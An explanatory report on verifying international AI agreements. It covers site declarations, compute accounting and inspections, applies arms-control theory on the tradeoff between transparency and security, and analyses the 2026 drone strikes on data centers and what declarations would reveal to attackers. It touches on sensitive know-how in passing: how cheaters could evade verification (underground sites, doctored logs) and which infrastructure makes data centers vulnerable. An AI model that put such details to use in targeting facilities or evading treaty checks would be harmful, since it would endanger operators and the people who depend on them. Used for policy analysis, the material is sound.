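# Security risks of opening AI facilities and compute records to outsiders

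## What would outsiders be shown, and why?

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping its promise to hold back. Arms inspectors have long done this at nuclear and chemical plants, using site visits, tamper-evident seals and satellite photographs. Researchers in AI governance now plan something similar for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Most of their plans start with the data center, because building a frontier model uses thousands of specialized chips for months, and that many chips need a building, a power supply and a great deal of cooling. To prove restraint, an owner has to let outsiders learn about the data center, and some of that information would also help someone bomb it, break into its networks or steal the models stored there. Writers on arms control call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

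Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently announced two measures that rivals may want to check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company announced on November 30 that it had moved the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build that model's successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are a few months apart.

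A competitor or a ministry in Beijing would struggle to verify these claims, because the delayed training run would take place in buildings they cannot enter. The 14-day promise is even harder to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, derides the period as far too short, but he also quotes Anthropic's promise to keep the new model away from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." That promise depends on the purpose of the work, which satellite images cannot show.

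Rivals also have reasons to distrust each other. When Amodei first argued for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). American officials doubt China too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites US Vice President Vance, who was unsure about any pause because China might not take one. More generally, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that restrains itself alone may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it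 may refuse limits if it cannot check that the other side is following them.

The inspected party is the side that opens its facilities, and the inspecting party is the side that checks them. Technical papers call these parties the prover and the verifier.

### Inside a frontier data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these facilities, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually within 10 km, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The hardware is mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. The chips sit in servers, which sit in racks. A large site may hold 100,000 chips or more.

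Two kinds of network connect them. One runs between the chips, which have to exchange data constantly while they train a model together. The other links the whole cluster to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues trace what happens to a message on that outer link: it passes a router at the edge of the site in encrypted form, a gateway inside strips the encryption, and the internal network carries the readable message to a server. The answer goes back along the same path. Where an outsider attaches equipment therefore matters a good deal, since a device behind the gateway handles readable traffic and a device in front of it handles ciphertext. (Some operators encrypt internal links as well.)

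The facility also includes an industrial plant for power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a site drawing one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million US homes. The facility as a whole needs roughly 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment. Cooling accounts for much of the difference, and the chillers and cooling towers stand outdoors or on the roof. The facility's management systems include software that assigns jobs to chips, sensors that report temperatures, fan speeds and power-supply readings, and controls for the cooling and electrical plant.

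Finally, the storage systems hold the training data, the code and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing the weights can take months on a cluster worth billions of dollars, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without access to the facility.

Outsiders can already see much of the physical plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost from news reports and satellite images, supplemented by building permits and company statements. The main step, according to the trade site TechSpot, is to identify the type of cooling in satellite images, count the units and the fans on each, and work out how much electricity the site must draw. This work is no longer limited to American sites, and the list in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on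 Huawei's data center at Horinger, in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that states can use with little or no permission from the country under suspicion: infrared imaging, electricity monitoring, customs data on chip shipments, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also lists ways to evade them, such as putting a data center underground or dumping its heat into a large body of water.

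From outside a facility, it is hard to tell what the chips are doing, and even their number can be uncertain. For one site TechSpot describes, the figure of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors came from Elon Musk's own statements. Power use gives some hints about activity, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell one kind of work from another from power measurements if the operator were trying to deceive. The job schedule, code, training data and weights stay hidden, as do the layout of the internal network and the guards' routines.

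### Three forms of openness

The least intrusive disclosure an inspected party can make is a site declaration, which states where a facility is and what it contains. It supports claims about capacity, including which sites the party has, how many chips they hold, and whether it has stopped building more. A rival can compare the declaration with satellite images and customs data. Declaring sites also makes any undeclared site found later a violation in itself. A declaration cannot show that the declared chips are doing permitted work.

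A useful declaration would probably have to list many sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several locations. A party that wanted to cheat might combine many clusters of, say, 5,000 chips each. In that case, listing only the few giant sites already known from satellite images would not reassure outsiders, and the inspected party would have to name smaller sites that outsiders may not know about.

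Compute records would show outsiders more. They are logs and summaries of which chips a cluster has, when they ran and on what work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of chip activity, lets the other side check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips running day and night for six weeks would have 100,000 × 24 × 42, or about 101 million, chip-hours available. If reliable records account for 90 million of them as work for customers, about 11 million are unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 50 million.

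Records like these could support a claim such as Anthropic's six-week delay, at least for the clusters they cover. Checking the 14-day promise would take more detail, because inspectors would have to learn which model did which research task, and why. In both cases the records must be reliable, and Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs as an obvious way to cheat. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record's contents without revealing them, can expose later editing but not a record that was false from the start. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest re-running a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. This makes the evidence much stronger, but it requires moving real code and data to that data center.

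On-site inspection and installed monitoring are the most intrusive measures. In the simplest version, inspectors count the chips and put up cameras to make sure none leave. In the fuller list from Wasil and colleagues, inspectors match chip serial numbers to the inventory, read activity logs, examine records of large training runs and look for signs of hardware tampering. Inspectors might come on a schedule, live at the site, or arrive at short notice after an accusation, which arms controllers call a challenge inspection. They might also interview staff or leave equipment behind, such as power meters or network taps, which are devices on a cable that copy or fingerprint the data passing through it.

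Inspections can support the claim that declarations and records match the physical machines, and installed monitoring can support it for the weeks between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. It also cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring, are not yet feasible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that with serious effort, states could have purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center within a few years.

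Until then, the options are crude. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that if states agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to switch the data centers off and check on them with inspectors and satellites. This seems right. Outsiders can confirm fairly easily that a building is dark and cold. It is harder to confirm that a building running at full power is doing only permitted work, which is the arrangement any developer with paying customers would want.

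### Who gets to look

The risks of disclosing a document depend on who receives it. Publishing it makes it available to every possible attacker at once, and the owner can never take it back. A rival state is the audience that most needs convincing, but it also has the best means of misusing the evidence.

An international body could conduct the inspections. Its inspectors might see a great deal but pass on only a finding to the other party. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes placing full-time auditors from a verification authority inside organizations that pose a high risk of forbidden research. It also proposes AI tools that screen code and experiment logs and report only what is relevant to compliance. The inspected party would then have to trust the security of the body's files and its staff, who may have ties to their home countries.

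Private auditing is the form of outside access that already exists. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, the key step in making promises about pace verifiable, and he points to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that US labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

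An American auditor hired by an American company may well satisfy customers, investors and US regulators, but it is hard to see why the Chinese government would accept the auditor's word. Inspected parties would generally be most comfortable sharing information with the recipients a foreign rival would find least convincing.

### Attackers and harms

Rival states are the most capable attackers. They have intelligence services, skilled hackers and missiles, and they may want to copy a model or slow its owner down. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Hostile insiders have fewer resources than states but already have access to the site. They can be employees, contractors or, once a site admits them, inspectors. Criminals mostly want money, through extortion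 or the sale of stolen files. Violent groups want to cause damage or get attention, and they may need only an address and a rough idea of which parts of the site are vital.

These attackers could do three kinds of harm. Physical attack covers the use of bombs, drones or arson against the computing halls or their power and cooling. Intrusion or sabotage means getting into the site's systems to spy, corrupt work or break equipment. An operator's systems may not be secure enough to make this difficult. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used its recent delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Theft of secrets covers the weights above all, but also code, training data and research plans. A spy with a camera and a good memory can steal some of these without touching a computer.

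Inspected parties can limit what they reveal, for instance through managed access, which lets them restrict what inspectors see as long as they still answer the compliance question. The table below leaves out such precautions. It shows only what an attacker could gain from each form of openness, not how likely or serious the result would be.

| Form of openness | Physical attack | Intrusion or sabotage | Theft of secrets |
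|---|---|---|---|
| Site declaration | Location, size and purpose of a site | Type of equipment in use | Total computing capacity |
| Compute records | Which clusters matter most, and when | Hardware, software and maintenance patterns | Size and timing of training runs, hints of research plans |
| Inspection or installed monitoring | Close view of power, cooling and guards | Physical contact with machines, a foreign device on the network | Proximity to weights, code and data |

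## Why can proof of restraint help an enemy?

The main theory of this problem comes from research on weapons treaties. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states rarely negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway, even though doing so would save them money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state with nothing to hide could let its rival come and look. They ask why states so often refuse.

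Proof of restraint can help an enemy because the visitors who check it see too much. Someone who comes to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also sees how soldiers guard it and what else it contains. Arms controllers call this collateral information, meaning whatever an inspection or record reveals beyond the fact in question. An enemy can use it in a war or an arms race even if the inspected party has kept every promise.

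### Two conditions for a deal

Coe and Vaynman model this idea as a game between an inspected party, which might secretly arm, and an inspecting party, which wants to prevent that. In each round, the inspecting party either offers to divide whatever is in dispute or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, a covert operation or an arms build-up of its own. The inspected party decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it also decides whether to spend money on arming, which succeeds only some of the time. In an AI version, arming might be a forbidden training run, and the costly action might be a crash program to catch up or an attack on a data center.

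Monitoring raises the chance that the inspecting party notices an attempt to arm, but it may also improve that party's prospects in a conflict. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough that the risk of detection deters cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting party would rather attack or race ahead than keep the deal.

In slightly simplified notation, let τ be the chance of detecting an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded. The transparency requirement is:

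δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight the players give to the next round compared with the present one, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a round, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the inspected party is if it succeeds than if the other side punishes it, and S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The security requirement is:

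1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what a conflict would be worth to the inspecting party, given what it has learned from monitoring at level τ. R is what the inspected party could expect from expelling the monitors and then arming. The 1 stands for the current round, and the right side is everything the two players have to share over time. The inequality holds when that total is enough to give each player at least as much as it would get from its alternative to the deal. The transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ, and the security requirement sets a maximum. When monitoring from outside is too weak to support a deal, a deal with inspections exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

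A hypothetical example shows how this can fail. Let δ be 0.9, which makes the total value 10, and let λ be 0.1. If S is 0.625 and the expected gain from cheating is 0.36, the floor is 0.6, so monitors need at least a 60% chance of catching an attempt in each round. If R is 3.6, W cannot go above 6. Suppose the monitors visit an isolated factory, and W reaches 6 only when their detection rate reaches 80%. Any arrangement with a detection rate between 60% and 80% will then work. But if the monitors have to walk through an air-defense command post, W might reach 6 at a detection rate of 30%. Monitoring good enough to satisfy one side would then tempt it to attack the other, so both keep arming although they would prefer a deal.

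If monitoring reveals nothing useful for a conflict, W stays flat. Coe and Vaynman prove that some imperfect level of monitoring will then always work, however tempting it is to cheat. The proof assumes that a state can arm only a little before the other side can react. A scheme that flagged a forbidden training run only after the developer had finished and copied the model would break that assumption. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and inspect. The results are similar, and a severe tradeoff for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

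### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

The theory has been tested on three sets of negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States could not check from outside whether Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because Iraq had already hidden much of this work. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to conceal a weapons program, and to the security office responsible for hiding such programs. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his bodyguard. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

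Inspections meant to prove restraint can also expose weakness, which a state may hide as carefully as a new weapon. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open where spies could watch. Land and air forces were much harder to check because a factory could switch from commercial aircraft to bombers, so limits on them needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks were low. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing British promises to defend it. An AI developer with less computing capacity than its rivals think would have the same reason to avoid an audit.

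In the early 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators discussed banning intermediate-range missiles, and the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive weapons plants. After 1985 the two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one, a sensor would check whether departing missiles were of the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

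These cases are good evidence that leaders knew about the tradeoff and acted on it. The Admiralty's memoranda and Saddam's recorded meetings are hard to explain otherwise. The cases are weaker evidence of how often the tradeoff decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the cases, not how much arming the tradeoff caused. Other things also changed between the failures and the successes. For example, the Soviet Union had a new leader by the time of the INF Treaty.

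The same history can support a different explanation. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which Vaynman wrote with Volpe, argues that the missiles themselves had become easier to identify, because the military moved them into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Two negotiations are too few to show which change mattered more, but either change would have made inspections less necessary.

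### Where do AI clusters fit?

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to examine which technologies make the tradeoff severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. A technology whose uses are hard to distinguish needs closer inspection, and each inspection of a highly integrated technology exposes more unrelated secrets. They apply these variables to 24 weapons and weapon platforms, which fall into four groups.

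| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites from 1970: almost no agreements |

The nuclear case shows that arms control can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States have accepted this partly because inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Space weapons were a harder case. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites served both armies and shipping companies. American officials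 thought that inspections close enough to settle the question would expose too much, and three rounds of talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose too much, and they expect military AI to end up there.

For an AI cluster, the answer seems to depend on what the developer promises. If it promises not to use its chips for one kind of research, inspectors have to distinguish that research from the other work the same machines can do, such as serving customers, running experiments and analyzing intelligence. These uses are hard to tell apart and the cluster is highly integrated, which puts it in the dead zone. But if the developer promises to own no more than a certain number of chips, or to switch a site off, inspectors don't have to tell one use from another. The cluster is then more like a warship,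 which is easy to recognize even though its owner does not want strangers aboard.

The forecast about AI also goes beyond the study's data, which deliberately exclude means of production and technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors. A data center full of AI chips is closer to these excluded technologies than to a drone. States can also partly choose how integrated AI is. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections expose less.

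Harack and colleagues are generally more optimistic and think workable tradeoffs are likely for most of the AI agreements they study. They say the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how specific it is to the question of compliance, and how much the rival can find out unaided. A list of cooling units, for example, is less sensitive than a plan of the leader's security arrangements.

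The tradeoff can disappear at the extreme of either of the last two factors. A device that revealed only that a developer had complied would give an enemy nothing to exploit. An inspection would also be harmless if the rival's spies already knew everything it could reveal beyond compliance. Real cases only approach these extremes. Declaring a giant site that satellite analysts have already mapped gives away little, but an inspector may still confirm what a rival had only guessed.

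Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about whether a check can be specific enough to reveal only its result. Vaynman and Volpe assume that checking an AI system requires access to its inner workings. Harack and colleagues hope that purpose-built hardware can check those workings and report only the result. Coe and Vaynman themselves mention that a trusted third party could do the same, but they warn that a rival may infiltrate it.

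### The argument over three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that with AI, the floor and the ceiling treated above as fixed will move, perhaps in the wrong directions. Daley imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Each fears that the other will learn too much, for instance about its development schedule, so each restricts the data it hands over. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance, so opponents of the treaty at home demand stronger proof. That requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Daley thinks better AI makes this worse because software that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at extracting secrets from innocent-looking records.

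Daley's main remedy is filterability. He thinks it is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they should not see. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state, and he expects such measures only to slow the loop.

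Daley's historical example is the negotiation over banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology.

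Parts of the record fit his loop well. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that conservative senators in the United States had insisted on an ironclad system, and that critics of a ban worked out elaborate ways a cheater might hide a test. New American data, which turned out to be wrong, also suggested that earthquakes and explosions were harder to tell apart than experts had thought.

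But American demands fell over these years. In the early 1960s, the United States typically asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it was asking for eight to ten, and then for seven. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. Better instruments probably helped. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* observed at the time that advances in seismology made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Despite continuing doubts and fierce domestic opposition, the two governments came within two or three inspections of each other.

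The Soviet position was less steady. Moscow proposed three inspections in 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies," according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It offered two or three again in December 1962, partly because Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out inspections. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position," which was close to what the British Admiralty had feared thirty years earlier. If he meant it, he may not have been able to accept any inspections safely, and no concession by Kennedy short of dropping them entirely would have produced a comprehensive ban.

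Governments can sometimes prove restraint without giving an enemy too much help. In Coe and Vaynman's account, this is possible when the least inspection needed to verify compliance is less than the most a state can safely allow. The United States and the Soviet Union, though suspicious of each other, found such a level for the INF Treaty by redesigning the inspections. Governments can also promise less, so that they need less inspection. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without inspections on each other's territory, but did not ban underground tests.

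This kind of settlement has a drawback. Burr and Montford note that underground testing became routine after the treaty, and nuclear weapons development continued. The closest equivalent for AI would be a cap on the number of chips, or an agreement to shut down certain sites, with no limit on the research developers do with the machines they keep. Outsiders could check much of that with little access, but such a treaty would still allow developers to make their models more capable by finding more efficient ways to train them.

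## Does disclosing data-center sites make them easier to attack?

A treaty that caps chips or shuts down certain sites would need a list of where the chips and sites are. Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centers in 2026, so an inspected party has good reason to ask how such a list would help its enemies. Disclosing the addresses of the largest sites probably adds very little risk, because anyone able to launch a long-range drone can already find them. Declaring sites would reveal more about small clusters, military clusters, and the kind of work each building does.

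### The strikes of 2026

On March 1, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS gave up on part of the recovery on September 15. It could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati availability zones (separate groups of data centers that back each other up), and its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups.

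From late September, Russian strikes on Ukraine damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Russia's Defense Ministry called this a "forced digital detox." Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Ukrainian drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo on October 8, hit another in the Kaluga region on October 9 and hit a third near Vladimir on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and the Kaluga site lost part of its equipment. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation and that they were the first on data centers in its campaign against Russian business. Within days, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

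*Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal on the first day. Over the following days, many Russians could not call a taxi, make payments or check their email. Yandex recovered most of its data within weeks. By November 10, it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. By December 2, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its storage service Disk, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

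The damage to AI hardware may have been small. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because these machines run on Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. But on October 26 Yandex said all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, but if its account is right, the attackers closed the building without destroying its most valuable AI machines.

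The strikes have also affected plans for sites that have not been hit. Iran explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The project is now reportedly under review, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centers. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

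### Why the buildings are hard to protect

The Council on Foreign Relations says data centers are vulnerable because they are large, they cannot be moved and their systems depend on each other. Most also stand above ground. The Kaluga site covers 1.4 million square feet, or about 18 soccer fields, and has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. A one-gigawatt site for frontier AI would have about 16 times that capacity.

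An attacker also doesn't have to reach the chips, because the chips need constant electricity and cooling. Brookings points out that losing key parts of either system can take a large cluster offline.

Operators prepare mostly for accidental failures. Meduza explains that diesel generators can cover a power cut, extra telecom links can replace a broken one, and automatic systems can put out a small fire. Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six major data centers and moving the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. This is sensible planning for accidents, which are unlikely to disable several sites at once. If each of six sites had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, three would fail in the same month about once in 50,000 months. But Ukraine hit three of the six in four days, and Yandex's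 cloud service went into emergency mode.

Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defense can help protect data centers, but Brookings warns that they are costly and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. They may also leave the outside power supply exposed. Building underground should protect the chips better, and a few European companies already run data centers in former Cold War shelters. Russia's state-controlled telecom company Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры с защитой от внешних угроз* (2026).

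Building data centers underground to protect them from attack would make verification harder. It can also hide them from satellites, so a rival could not easily tell whether the owner feared bombs or wanted to cheat. If more operators build this way, inspecting parties will learn less from outside observation and depend more on declarations and visits.

### What was already public

Iran and Ukraine did not need a treaty declaration to find the buildings they attacked in 2026. They may have used satellites, spies, public documents or some mixture. The accounts by the Council on Foreign Relations and Brookings cover the damage and the motives but not how the attackers located the buildings.

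The attackers who sent drones against two Yandex data centers could have learned much about the sites from public documents alone. Bitshield's *Где находятся дата-центры Яндекса и что известно об их мощности*, a post on a Russian security site, notes that Yandex's public description listed its five main data centers by town. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports that Yandex had also called the Kaluga site its most powerful in Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations links to a post on Yandex's company blog for the location of the supercomputers.

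The locations of many data centers are already public. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a public directory of more than 12,000 data centers in 179 countries. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of individual frontier AI sites. Developers can do little to prevent such disclosure. According to Brookings, a large site needs a high-capacity grid connection and often permits and environmental reviews, and these procedures tend to leave public records.

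Companies have found it difficult to withdraw such information once it is public. On October 8, RBC-Ukraine's *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ* reported that Yandex's map service was blurring the satellite images of four of its data centers, including Sasovo and Kaluga. Nobody outside the company seems to know when the blurring began, but it was in place by that evening, and drones hit Kaluga the next day. A blurred patch also shows people where to look, and they can get clear images from another provider. Cloud.ru, another Russian cloud company, no longer names the sites it uses, but trade reviews still list five, according to Bitshield's *Дата-центры Cloud.ru*.

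A new site's location is easier to keep secret than an older one's. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex opened "secret" availability zones after the strikes, so the company evidently saw some value in secrecy. Public knowledge of even the older sites has gaps. Antoniuk writes that Yandex had five data centers, while Meduza counts six major ones. A complete and truthful declaration would settle such questions for a rival's military planners as well as its inspectors.

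### What a declaration would add

A declaration helps an attacker only if it contains new information. Let q be the chance that the attacker could locate a site unaided, a the chance that it would attack a site it had located, and a′ the chance that it would attack after reading the declaration. The declaration then raises the chance of an attack by a′ − qa. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this increase depends on the type of site and on what the owner discloses.

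| Hypothetical declaration | q | a | a′ | Added chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant site, address only | 98% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Small site, address only | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7 percentage points |
| Giant site, address and military use | 98% | 10% | 15% | 5.2 percentage points |

Disclosing a giant site's address adds almost no risk here, because an attacker would very likely have found it anyway. Disclosing a small site's address adds 35 times as much risk. Describing what a giant site does can also be risky, even though its address is public, because the description may make an attacker more interested in it.

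Real attacks suggest that motive matters more than knowing the address. CEOBS cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, compared with the 12,000 data centers in the directory, and the best-documented attacks happened during wars already under way. Three of Yandex's six major sites had not been attacked as of October 12, although the company had publicly listed the towns of at least two of them. This evidence is limited, since nobody can count the attacks that did not happen because the attacker never learned that a site existed.

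Besides the address, a declaration might reveal which building holds which work. This information is often less public than the address, and it could determine whether a strike destroys an AI cluster or only interrupts email. The reported survival of Yandex's supercomputers suggests how large that difference can be. A treaty that caps the total number of chips does not require this detail in the declaration. The owner could declare one total for the whole site and show inspectors the individual buildings when they come to count.

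Backup capacity is also sensitive. An attacker who knew how many sites an operator could lose before its services failed would know how many to hit. A complete list of sites and their sizes would let a rival estimate that number, even if no single entry was secret. A declaration can at least leave out which site takes over from which, since that does not affect how many chips the operator owns.

Disclosing military use could give an attacker a motive. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was hit for its role in American military and intelligence operations. An attacker may also cite the disclosure as a legal defense, since the laws of war allow armies to strike objects that contribute effectively to military action. But declaring a site civilian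 would not necessarily protect it. Ukraine attacked Yandex in retaliation and to pressure the Russian economy, even though Yandex's servers ran taxi, payment and email services.

The risk also depends on who sees the disclosure. A rival state with its own satellites would learn little from the address of a giant site, but an arsonist might learn something from a public list. On October 18 somebody reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, in an attack allegedly commissioned by Russia. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was Starlink satellite equipment. If so, a public declaration describing the building's contents could have helped the attackers. A confidential declaration to the other treaty parties avoids most of this risk while still letting them check the list.

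### Chips that a military will not declare

This reasoning is fairly reassuring for commercial AI campuses, but it doesn't answer the objection armies are likely to raise. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions when they assess verification, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses. If developers can split up a training run, a list of sites must cover small clusters, and under those conditions it would probably include some on military bases.

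An army has strong reasons to keep its computing clusters off the list of disclosed sites. Being hard to find may be a small cluster's main protection. Its address could also reveal the location of something more important than the chips, such as a command post. An enemy would especially want to destroy computers that help an army fight, either at the start of a war or in a preventive strike if it fears losing the AI race.

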